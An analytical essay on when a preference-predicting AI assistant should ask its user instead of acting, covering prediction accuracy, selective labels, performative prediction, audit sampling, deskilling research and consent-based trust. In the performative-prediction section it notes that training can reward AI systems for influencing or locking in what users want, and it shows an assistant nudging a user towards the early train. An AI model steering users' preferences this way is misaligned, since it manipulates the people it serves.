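Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PRIVACYSIM*, asked nine leading language models to predict how 1,000 real users had answered questions about sharing data. The models were given some combination of a user's demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy, but none of the user's earlier decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of answers. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this is well above guessing, but far too low to justify acting on someone's behalf. Larger models and more reasoning made almost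 no difference. The models seem to have lacked information about the person more than the ability to reason about it. If so, later models won't necessarily do better unless they have more information about the user.

Wu and colleagues' model did have access to people's earlier decisions, which probably explains much of its higher score of 85.1%. Even so, about 110 of its guesses above the 0.91 confidence threshold were wrong, about a tenth of all its mistakes. Asking users whenever confidence fell below the threshold would prevent the other nine-tenths, but users would have to answer three requests in four, and the rule would still miss the mistakes above the threshold.

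The model's mistakes also differ in how easily a user would notice them. On payment details it matched only 59.1% of people's answers, mainly because it refused requests that they would have allowed. Users would soon notice these refusals, since a purchase can't go through without a card number. On employment details and travel history, the model would have granted 28.6% of the requests that people refused. A user would probably not notice that a shopping site had received their employer's name.

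### When the person errs too, or can undo the mistake

Asking helps only if the person's answer is better than the predictor's guess, and people make plenty of mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' study, 97% of participants at least once shared data that a task did not need. In Milli and colleagues' model, the less rational a person is, the more a robot can eventually gain by overruling her, although it takes longer to learn from her orders because they are less reliable.

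In the running example, asking is worthwhile even if the woman sometimes answers wrongly. The assistant's five mistakes lose her 2,500 minutes. If she answers all 50 questions herself and gets a share e of them wrong, she loses 50 + 25,000 × e minutes, which is less than 2,500 as long as e is below 9.8%. It seems unlikely that she would be wrong more often than that about whether she wants to see an old friend. She may well be when the question is technical, such as whether an app needs her location, so the argument for asking is much weaker there. One question a week is probably too few to make her approve things carelessly, as people do when they are prompted constantly.

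Undoing a mistake may also take less effort than preventing it. Suppose the assistant declines the invitations and lists them in a weekly summary, and the woman can reverse any of them in five minutes. Reversing five would take her 25 minutes, half the time she would need to answer 50 questions. For decisions like these, telling her afterwards is better than asking beforehand, provided that she reads the summary and the host still has room. But if she overlooks just one of the five, she spends 20 minutes reversing the other four and loses 500 on the one she missed, more than ten times what the questions would have taken.

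Some acts can't be undone. A user can't recall an employment record once another company has copied it. The clearest cases are medical. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why nobody can confirm a prediction about a patient who has lost the ability to decide. There may be no record of what she wanted, and she can't answer now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never can. If she recovers, illness may have changed her views so much that her answer no longer shows what she would have said before. Nothing then shows that the prediction was wrong, and the next one is made with just as much confidence.

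In such cases it is best to ask beforehand, while the person can still answer. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that developers should put as much effort into helping people record their wishes as into predicting them. They give two reasons. First, a choice someone has stated is direct evidence of what she wants, while even a highly accurate prediction is an inference from patterns. Second, stating a choice is an act of self-determination with moral weight of its own. Someone who cares only about welfare can use only the first reason, but it is enough to support asking early.

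Many people never record their wishes in advance, and the documents are often too vague for the decision that arises. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in several hospitals in which the orders in patients' records matched the wishes they had expressed only 30.2% of the time. Asking prevents an error only if the answer reaches the people who act on it. Earp and colleagues discuss the suggestion that a predictor draft a person's instructions and that she correct them while she still can. Without her review, nobody could check the prediction.

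Most of the assistant's 1,000 decisions need no outside requirement to ask. If it books the wrong train, she notices the same day, and the 5% rule handles such cases well enough. A requirement is justified for a kind of decision if a mistake could do serious harm that she would not notice or could not undo, her own answer is likely to be more accurate than the prediction, and nobody has good evidence that the predictor's confidence is warranted for that kind of decision. Declining invitations she hasn't seen, disclosing sensitive data and withholding life-saving treatment can all meet these conditions, though a predictor with a long, checked record on one of them could be exempted. The requirement cannot help with kinds of decision that nobody has recognised as risky.

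## Asking as a way to keep the predictor correct

The assistant's 97% accuracy was measured against answers the woman had already given, so the figure holds only while she and her circumstances stay roughly the same. An assistant that stops asking because it is accurate gets no new answers, so it may become less accurate over time while still reporting the same confidence.

Calculating the value of information for one decision at a time leaves out how an answer affects later decisions. An answer that could not change today's booking may still change how the assistant handles the next thousand. The first few answers can matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues' model became 10.8% more accurate once it had one to four of a user's past answers.

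### Learning only from what was tried

A court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show why past decisions are a poor test of a new predictor. The records contain outcomes ("labels", in machine learning) only for the people judges chose to release, who are not a random sample.

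D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When a program would have refused a loan that an officer had made, D'Amour could check the program's decision against whether the borrower repaid, but this was impossible when the program would have lent and the officer had refused. The company's records therefore show the lender's losses from bad loans but not the applicants' losses from wrong refusals.

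Retraining on more of the same data can make a predictor worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct a case that fits a lender with two groups of applicants, one making up nine-tenths of the total, all of whom would repay. The lender's model has a single adjustable weight, so raising its score for one group lowers its score for the other. The weight starts out slightly in favour of the smaller group, so the lender lends only to them, and they all repay. Retraining on those repayments pushes the weight further in their favour, to the limit of its permitted range. If the range is wide, the model predicts with near certainty that the other nine-tenths would default, although no applicant ever has. If the model had been trained on everyone's outcomes, its weight would have been set to zero and the lender would have accepted every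 applicant.

Computer scientists study a simpler version of the problem called "apple tasting", which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a spam filter, whose users rarely check the messages it removes.

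They also restate an early result that measures the handicap. Take a method that would learn the truth about every apple, and suppose that it would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. A randomised version that learns only by tasting makes, on average over T apples, no more than this number of mistakes:

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

If the fully informed method makes at most one mistake of each kind, or two in total, the taster makes at most about 15 mistakes in 50 apples and 64 in 1,000. These are only upper limits, but Raman and colleagues prove that for some tasks the mistakes do keep growing with the square root of T.

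One of their examples applies to the invitations. Suppose the woman wants to accept invitations from only one host among very many, and the assistant doesn't know which. If she corrected every mistake, it would make only one, declining that host's first invitation. If it learns only from the invitations it accepts, it has to send her to many dull events or risk declining the right host forever. If instead she welcomes every host but one, an assistant that accepts everything until corrected makes only one mistake, because she tells it about the first bad evening.

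So the assistant has most to learn about whichever act produces no visible result. With invitations, that act is declining. With personal data it is usually sharing, because refusals are easier to notice. Unlike the apple taster, the assistant can also ask whether she would have liked to go, which takes a minute of her time instead of an evening.

### Preferences that change

Even a complete set of answers goes out of date. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Of the 54 people whose ratings of the importance of extending their lives could be compared over time, only 33 (61%) kept the same view. At least 80% kept the same view on each of the other five preferences, such as being comfortable or staying independent. The overall share who said extending their lives was important looked fairly steady, going from 43% to 32% and then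 to 39%. A predictor checked only against this group average would have seemed accurate, even though about two in five patients had changed their minds on the question that matters most for life-saving treatment.

The review *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* reports that end-of-life preferences changed in studies that surveyed people more often and for longer. Earlier reviews had found these preferences stable, but they relied on studies that surveyed people only twice, a short time apart. The review attributes the change partly to projection bias, people's tendency to assume that their present preferences will last. If so, a patient can't reliably say now what she will want later, because she is likely to expect too little change.

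AI agents also have trouble keeping up with changing preferences. According to *BeliefShift* (2026), most tests of agents treat anything a user has said as permanently true. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user who went off spicy food and pork and took up Cantonese cooking. An agent that kept rewriting a summary of her tastes crossed out the old ones. An agent that searched through stored records did worse across her 20 tasks, mainly because it failed to retrieve records it already had. *HorizonBench* (2026) links its models' errors to a tendency to favour older evidence over newer. Asking more questions would not fix either fault, since the agents already had the evidence and used it badly.

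In the running example, suppose the woman's answers change on about 7% of decisions over a year. If the assistant learns nothing in that time, its accuracy falls from 97% to about 90%.

### Predictions that supply their own evidence

When a bank decides that a borrower is risky and charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to forecast. They also give a small mathematical example, which works for train bookings with some invented numbers.

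Left alone, the woman would take the early train on 70% of office days. But the assistant's bookings influence her, because colleagues start arranging meetings around her arrival. Suppose her chance of taking the early train rises by one percentage point for every five points by which the assistant's prediction exceeds 50%. The assistant starts by predicting 70%, and she takes the early train 74% of the time. After retraining on that, it predicts 74%, and she takes it 74.8% of the time. The process settles at 75%, where the prediction matches her behaviour.

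Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, since retraining would return the same model. It would look perfectly calibrated when checked against her behaviour, but the assistant itself caused five of the 75 percentage points. The model with the smallest average squared error predicts 83%, and she then takes the early train only 77% of the time. It overstates her preference but has the smaller error because it makes her behaviour easier to predict. A developer who compared the two models by that error alone would choose the one that pushes her harder towards the early train.

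Retraining settles down only if the predictor's influence is weak enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that with strong influence, there may be no single stable model. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that some common ways of training AI systems reward them for influencing or locking in what users want. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

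Asking helps with part of this. The list of trains she took mixes her choices with the assistant's. If she took the early train only because it was already booked, asking which train she would pick today separates the two. But she may have come to prefer the early train. Then she will say so, and no question will reveal how much of that preference came from the assistant.

### How much a few answers buy

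None of this determines how often to ask. The closest thing to a general answer comes from work on label-efficient prediction, where a forecaster can see the right answer only a limited number of times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, worked out the best guarantee a forecaster can have for a given number of answers.

The forecaster makes n decisions and chooses each time among N options, which could be N rival models of the woman's tastes. Each decision carries a loss between 0 and 1. After acting, it may ask for the right answer, and it can do this about m times in all. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of whichever single option would have done best over the whole period. *Prediction Learning and Games*, a 2006 book by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, gives a simple method whose expected regret is at most:

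n × √(2 ln N / m)

The method keeps a weight for every option and picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. After each act, it asks with probability m/n. When it asks, it lowers each option's weight according to how badly that option would have done, counting the answer n/m times to make up for the decisions it didn't ask about.

Dividing the bound by n limits the average regret per decision to √(2 ln N / m). This limit depends on the number of answers the forecaster gets, not the share of decisions they cover, so 50 answers give the same guarantee per decision whether the forecaster makes 1,000 decisions or 100,000. Halving the limit takes four times as many answers. With two rival models, the limit is about 0.17 mistakes per decision for 50 answers, 0.08 for 200, and 0.04 if the forecaster asks about all 1,000 decisions.

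These numbers are too loose to set a budget with. An extra 0.17 mistakes per decision would mean 167 more mistakes a year from an assistant that now makes 30. The bound is loose because it has to hold even if an opponent picks the answers to mislead the forecaster, and the book shows that it gets much tighter when one option is almost always right. The worst-case bound can't be improved much, since no method with m answers can guarantee an average regret below 0.14/√m, or about 0.02 for 50 answers. The theorem does show that the first answers help a lot and that the benefit of further answers falls off steeply.

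Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove that the average regret can shrink towards zero even if the number of answers grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The assistant could therefore ask less and less often, as long as it never stopped asking. This result is less reassuring when preferences change, because regret is measured against the best single option for the whole period. If the woman's tastes have changed, even the best single model of them may not be much good. To keep up with her, the assistant has to go on asking at a fairly steady rate.

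The coin matters as well. In this setting a forecaster has to decide at random when to ask, because a fixed schedule leaves it blind to whatever happens off the schedule. An assistant that asks only on Mondays learns about Mondays. (Apple tasting is more forgiving. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, show that a learner can manage without randomness if one of the rules it is considering fits every apple exactly.)

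### Fifty audit questions a year

An audit question is one the assistant asks the woman about a randomly chosen decision to check its predictions, not to settle a doubtful case. Suppose the assistant asks 50 of these a year, one for every 20 decisions, and its maker re-examines the model if four or more of her answers differ from the predictions.

If accuracy is still 97%, the sample will contain 1.5 errors on average, and the alarm will sound about 6% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 90%, the sample will contain five on average, and the alarm will sound about 75% of the time. That seems worth 50 minutes, since a fall to 90% would add 70 mistakes and 1,400 minutes of repairs a year.

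But the woman would notice those 70 mistakes without an audit, because she has to cancel the wrong bookings. A jump from 30 reversals a year to 100 is a much clearer signal than a handful of odd answers in a sample of 50. For mistakes that people see and bother to correct, complaints and reversals serve the same purpose as an audit without taking up time on decisions that went well.

The audit is needed to find mistakes that produce no complaints. An assistant that counts every unreversed act as a success will score 100% on the invitations it declined, including the five she would have accepted. A random sample would probably miss all five. Each has a 5% chance of being sampled, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Even finding one would probably achieve little, because a sound predictor would also make about one error in 50 answers.

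Changing which decisions the audit questions cover helps more than adding questions. If the assistant draws ten of its 50 audit questions at random from the 50 declined invitations, the chance of catching at least one of the five errors rises to 69%. With twenty, it rises to 93%. The maker only needs to know which kinds of decision have results that she would never see, not where the errors are. Those kinds are usually obvious from what the act does.

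A company can check its predictor by spreading questions over its users. If 1,000 people share a model that wrongly declines one invitation in ten, asking each of them about one invitation would reveal about 100 errors. This works for faults in the shared model but would miss a fault that affects only one user.

Twenty questions about invitations will probably reveal that the assistant is declining the wrong ones, but on average they will prevent only two of the five errors. Once the maker knows about the fault, there is a case for requiring the assistant to ask her about every invitation. The audit is useful because it shows where such a requirement belongs.

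### Careless answers

Audits also depend on her reading the questions. If each question shows what the assistant did and asks her to confirm it, and she confirms half of them without reading, a true error rate of 10% will look like 5%, and the chance of an alarm will drop from 75% to about 24%. If the question instead leaves the choice open and she picks at random between two options one time in ten, a sound assistant will appear to be wrong 7.7% of the time, and more than half of all years will have a false alarm.

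Careless answers are a further problem for a predictor that learns from them. The label-efficient method counts each answer n/m times, which is twenty times at this rate of asking, even if the answer is careless. Asking more often gives the predictor more answers, but if she starts to approve requests without thinking, those answers are less useful and may make the predictor worse. Fifty answers she has thought about would probably keep it more accurate than a thousand she hasn't.

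### Asking afterwards

In the label-efficient problem, the forecaster acts before asking, and the guarantee still holds. A question asked to check the predictor can therefore wait until after the act.

Asking first has an advantage, because the answer can prevent a mistake as well as reveal it. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a forecaster that can learn the best option before it acts. With two options, 1,000 decisions and 200 questions, its regret is at most about 35, compared with 83 for the method that asks afterwards. The gap narrows quickly as the number of questions falls. In the running example, 50 random questions asked in advance would prevent one or two ordinary mistakes a year, saving her perhaps thirty minutes. But they would also interrupt her fifty times and delay the booking each time. She may well prefer to go through the same questions in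 one sitting at the end of the month, ideally without seeing what the assistant did until she has answered.

The need for fresh answers is therefore a reason to ask about only a sample of acts, weighted towards those whose results the person never sees. Most of these questions can be asked afterwards, but an answer given afterwards does not authorize the act. If the woman says on Friday whether she would have wanted Tuesday's booking, her answer corrects or confirms the prediction, but she did not permit the booking when the assistant made it.

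## Asking as practice in deciding

Answering the assistant's questions may make the woman better at deciding, as well as improving the assistant. If the assistant decides nearly everything for her, she may get worse at deciding, even if it predicts every choice correctly and she catches the trains she would have chosen. Any harm would come later, when the assistant fails, when she faces a decision it can't make, or when she has to judge whether to keep relying on it.

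### Mill on using one's judgment

John Stuart Mill made the classic version of this argument in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he gave three reasons not to follow custom blindly. The people whose experience shaped the custom may have seen too little or misread what they saw. The custom may suit most people but not this one. And even when a custom is good and suits the person, following it only because it is the custom trains none of their abilities. Mill held that people exercise perception, judgment and moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used".

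The third reason applies even if the predictor is always right. The woman gets what suits her, but in Mill's words she gains "no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best". Mill thought wanting things takes practice too, and that people who always ask what is usual end up with no strong wishes of their own.

Mill makes two claims that a welfarist needs to separate. The first is about what sort of person it is good to be. Mill grants that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without exercising the abilities used in making choices, but he asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. Someone who thinks welfare consists of pleasure, or of getting what one wants, can ignore that question, but Mill would not, because he counts individuality among the elements of well-being.

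The other claim is that people who use their judgment will, as a result, choose better later, live fuller lives and set examples that others can learn from. This claim matters on any account of welfare, but it needs evidence, and the comparison with muscles provides little. Exercising an arm doesn't strengthen the legs, and if judgment works the same way, choosing trains will make the woman better only at choosing trains.

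### What one choice leaves for the next

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more modest version of the argument in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014). People who choose for themselves learn about the options and their own tastes, and they use what they learn in later choices. People learn little from a default, the option that takes effect if they do nothing.

Defaults based on a person's own past choices are likely to be the most accurate, but they can also limit what she tries. Suppose an assistant books Italian restaurants for a woman because she used to choose them. She enjoys the meals, so nothing looks wrong, and she never finds out that she would like Cantonese food more. If the assistant asked "Italian again?", she would say yes, as predicted. The question would help her only if it included an unfamiliar option.

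Sunstein also considers default voting. A state might record a vote for whichever party a citizen chose last time, unless she tells it otherwise. For loyal voters the prediction would usually be right and would save them a trip to the polls. Sunstein objects that voting calls for voters' active engagement. A welfarist can put this objection in terms of results. Citizens whose votes are cast automatically have less reason to follow politics, and parties have less reason to persuade them. Government gets worse as a result, which harms everyone, including those who still follow politics.

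### How a good default can leave everyone worse off

The economists Carlin, Gervais and Manso have modelled this kind of harm to others in financial decisions. Their 2013 paper, *Libertarian Paternalism, Information Production, and Financial Decision Making*, shows that an informative default can make a whole population worse off, even when everyone is rational and the default is accurate, though incomplete. Their 2010 working paper, *Libertarian Paternalism, Information Sharing, and Financial Decision-Making*, gives the equations.

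Each person has to pick a number, such as a savings rate, and her loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the number that would suit her best. The best number is the sum of a part that is the same for everyone and a part that is particular to her. A planner knows the common part and can set it as the default. Each person can also make an effort, e, to find out her own best number. Her chance of success is:

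e + α × ē

Here ē is the average effort in the population, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much people learn from one another. The burden of the effort is ce²/2, where c is a constant.

Write L for the loss a person expects if she doesn't find out her number. A little more effort raises her chance of avoiding L, so she adds effort until the extra burden, ce, equals L. Her effort is therefore L/c. A default reduces L, because someone who learns nothing can fall back on it, and so it also reduces effort. The expected total loss per person, including the burden of effort, is:

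L − (1 + 2α) × L²/(2c)

The table shows this calculation with invented numbers. L is 12 without a default and 10 with one, c is 25, and α is 0.9.

| | No default | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per person | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Chance of finding the best number | 91% | 76% |
| Expected loss from poor choices | 1.06 | 2.40 |
| Burden of effort | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Total | 3.94 | 4.40 |

The default makes everyone about 12% worse off. Each person is right to put in less effort, given what she herself stands to lose. But her effort also helped others learn, which she has no reason to take into account, and everyone else puts in less effort too. If people learn nothing from one another (α = 0), the default helps, lowering the total from 9.12 to 8.00.

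By Proposition 2 of the working paper, a default can reduce welfare only if α is above one half, meaning that the average effort others put into learning helps a person more than half as much as her own. Learning must also be fairly easy, and the part of the decision that is common to everyone must not matter too much. The planner always does best with either a fully informative default or none, so a deliberately vague default is never the best choice. The result is purely theoretical, so it's unclear how many real decisions meet these conditions. Carlin and colleagues suggest that a fund which shifts to safer assets as investors age makes a good default, since people's needs are similar. They are more doubtful about defaults for life annuities, where needs vary and mistakes are hard to reverse.

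The model gives a weaker argument against a personal predictor. Its planner knows only what people have in common, whereas the woman's assistant also knows a good deal about her. If the assistant knew her best number exactly, L would be zero, she would make no effort, and she would lose nothing. But everyone in the model decides only once, so it leaves out the loss that worries Sunstein, which is that saving effort now could make her less able to make the next decision.

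### Skills lost and kept when AI does the work

Researchers have begun to test whether people lose abilities when AI does the work for them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. A version that worked like ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48%, but after losing access, these students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version with instructions designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

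Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. The AI group had a chatbot that knew the answers, but it disappeared without warning, and everyone then did three more problems alone. The effect size, d, is the gap in problems solved, in standard deviations.

| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | d | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
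|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The repeat of the fractions experiment is more reliable than the original. In the original, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the repeat, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the effect fell by more than half. The difference in skipping was also no longer statistically significant.

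The harm was concentrated among people who used the chatbot to get answers directly. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints or explanations. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the test beforehand. Each experiment lasted around fifteen minutes, with no follow-up test.

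Two smaller studies had similar results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it (d = 0.74), and those who had delegated the work scored lowest. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request AI help. Those who requested help did worse afterwards, and those who reasoned more on their own improved more.

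These studies mostly show people failing to learn something. The evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

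A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share that found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final share was no better or worse than at the start.

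Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients when their unaided work declined, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a loss like the Polish one, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors, by a rough conversion, allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. And AI may help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study had only six doctors.

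*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews much of this research and concludes that it doesn't establish lasting loss of skill. That seems right, since there is good evidence that people who let AI supply the answers learn less and do worse immediately afterwards, but little evidence about the effects over months or years.

### Doing a task and making a decision

These studies test tasks where the right answer is the same for everyone, such as doing a sum or spotting a growth on a screen. None of them measures the ability to decide. Whether the woman should go to an event or accept a treatment depends partly on what she cares about, and she may have to work that out as she chooses. Someone could get worse at fractions without getting worse at such decisions, or the reverse.

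The closest study is about judging news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people classified news items as real or fake over a month. In each session they rated some items, discussed them with a chatbot and then rated new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21% on average, but on the new items they were 15.3% less accurate in week four than at the start. Their accuracy at the beginning of each session, before they had talked to the chatbot, didn't change significantly, so they may have been worse only just after relying on it. The task required a kind of judgment, but each item had a correct answer.

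Deciding well also involves knowing when one doesn't know enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people in which about 35% of answers were "I don't know" without AI advice and about 1% with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the share with advice to only 7%. The study measured what people did while the advice was in front of them, so it doesn't show that they lost the ability to withhold judgment.

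Researchers could directly test whether being asked keeps people able to decide by randomly giving them either an assistant that acts on its predictions or one that asks permission, then removing the assistant after some months. Everyone would then face unfamiliar choices about their own lives, and researchers could record how often they reversed those choices and how satisfied they were later. Until someone runs such a test, the claim rests on an analogy with task skills, which is plausible because both kinds of ability involve gathering facts and comparing options.

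### Pressing "approve"

Even if deciding takes practice, a permission prompt may not provide any. When the assistant writes "Book the 9:10? Approve / Decline", it has already found the trains and compared them. The woman only has to agree, and people who see many such prompts often agree without reading them. Mill would have likened this to following custom, which he thought gave no practice in choosing.

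This is a strong objection to most existing prompts, but changing the question can meet it. The assistant could show her two or three options and how they differ, and ask her to choose before it reveals its prediction. The studies of skill give this some support. The protective version of the mathematics tutor avoided most of the harm, and people who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which contrastive explanations, which compare one option with another, improved people's later unaided performance more than one-sided explanations did.

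Questions like these take longer to answer, so she can't answer many of them. Sunstein notes that people sometimes want others to choose for them because their mental "bandwidth" is limited. Choosing a delivery slot might also use up attention she needs for a harder decision. As with audits, a few considered answers are likely to be more useful than hundreds of careless ones.

### Skills not worth keeping

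Many abilities are not worth keeping up. Suppose the assistant is unavailable for one month a year, so the woman has to make about 83 small decisions herself, and each takes two minutes longer because she is out of practice. She loses about 166 minutes. Answering all 1,000 questions to stay in practice would take her 1,000 minutes, far more than it could save. Fifty minutes of practice a year would be worthwhile if it prevented about a third of the loss. Nobody knows whether it would, but little is at stake either way.

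The case for asking is stronger if a skill supports other abilities or if lacking it could lead to a serious mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that people could leave fractions to a calculator, but that someone who never masters them can't go on to algebra. Choosing delivery slots may not support any other important ability, but choosing how to spend her evenings might teach her what she enjoys and whom she wants to keep in touch with, which she will need to know when she decides whether to move to another city. She also needs some judgment to supervise the assistant. If she no longer has a view about which invitations are worth accepting, she can't tell when it is declining the wrong ones, and her answers to audit questions become less useful.

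### Making people choose for their own good

Sunstein's own objection is that insisting on choice can be paternalistic. Many people would rather let an institution they trust choose their health plan or pension. He calls it "choice-requiring paternalism" when an institution overrides that wish. If people may take a default instead of choosing, he regards asking them as libertarian paternalism, which steers people but leaves them free to go another way, and he often finds it attractive. If they have to choose, the paternalism is no longer libertarian.

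A welfarist should worry about paternalism here, even without thinking it wrong in itself. An assistant that keeps asking after the woman has told it to stop is overriding her actual answer because it predicts that practice in deciding will do her good. The evidence for that prediction is much weaker than the evidence about which train she prefers, so it would be odd to rely on it while distrusting predictions about trains.

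She may misjudge what delegating does to her, however. Wu, Belem and Fu found that people's scores with AI help overestimated how well they would do without it, so a good record with the assistant is a poor guide to how she would manage alone. This is a reason to let her try an occasional decision unaided to see how she does, but not to forbid her from opting out.

Requiring people to choose is easier to defend when others benefit from their learning. This applies to default voting, and to the financial decisions in Carlin and colleagues' model if people learn enough from one another. In these cases the requirement protects other people, so it isn't mainly paternalistic. It is also easier to defend for students, who are in school to learn, and the best evidence of harm comes from a school.

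### Questions that give practice

The argument supports asking about a few decisions. It applies best to those the woman may someday have to make without the assistant, where a mistake would matter and her tastes are still forming. Choices about medical treatment, large purchases, work and friendships can qualify. Most train bookings and subscription renewals don't, even if the assistant is sometimes wrong about them.

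In the running example, the assistant might ask her one open question a month. It would describe the options without recommending one, include at least one that her record wouldn't suggest, and wait for her answer before telling her what it expected. At four minutes each, the questions would take 48 minutes a year. Some could also serve as audit questions. An audit question can come after the assistant acts, but a practice question should usually come before, because she will probably think harder about an answer that decides what the assistant does. She should also be able to tell the assistant to stop asking.

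## Asking as a support for trust in institutions

Missed errors, outdated predictions and lack of practice mostly harm the person the predictor serves. Failing to ask can also harm people who only hear about it. If a hospital treats a man without asking and he is glad of the result, his neighbour may still avoid that hospital.

### The trust-promotion argument

Writers on medical ethics have developed this idea most fully. Eyal (2014), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, draws on several of them, including Onora O'Neill, Sissela Bok, Jennifer Jackson and Torbjörn Tännsjö, to construct what he calls the trust-promotion argument:

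1. People need to trust doctors and medical institutions if they are to seek medical advice, follow it and take part in research.
2. So it is usually wrong to put that trust at risk.
3. Coercion, deception, manipulation and other breaches of the usual consent rules put it seriously at risk.
4. So the usual consent rules are justified.

This version is deliberately simplified, and the writers it draws on disagree about much else. It treats trust as a means to better health, so a welfarist can accept it.

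Eyal describes several ways that breaking the consent rules could lower trust. Patients who learn that doctors sometimes impose treatment may stay away out of fear. Patients who catch a doctor lying may stop believing doctors, even when the advice is good. Patients treated without consent may become angry, doubt their doctor's good will and competence, and ignore her advice. Asking may also be a ritual that builds trust whatever the answer is.

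Eyal cites research linking African Americans' mistrust of medicine to fewer visits to doctors, less organ donation and lower participation in trials. This mistrust goes back to slavery and to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with untreated syphilis. But the study did terrible harm to those men, so it is weak evidence of how people react when an institution correctly guesses what someone wants and acts on the guess.

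### When every prediction is right

The argument can still apply to a predictor that makes no mistakes, because outsiders can rarely check whether a prediction was right but can often find out whether anyone asked.

Suppose people believe that one hospital in ten is careless about patients' wishes, and that careless hospitals skip asking half the time. If careful hospitals always ask, a single report of treatment without asking shows that the hospital is careless. If careful hospitals also skip asking when they are sure of the answer, which happens 30% of the time, the same report leaves only about a 16% chance that the hospital is careless. The careful hospitals have treated all their patients as they wished, but they have made the careless ones harder to spot. A hospital could publish how accurately it predicts patients' answers instead of always asking, but the public would have to trust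 the figure.

In a nationally representative survey, Sunstein asked about 500 Americans to imagine an online bookseller that knows what they will want to buy. If the seller offered to send them those books and charge their credit card, 41% said they would sign up. Only 29% approved of the seller enrolling people without their explicit consent, even though anyone could return a book or leave the programme. For a home monitor that reorders things like soap and toilet paper, 38% would sign up and 31% approved of enrolling people without consent.

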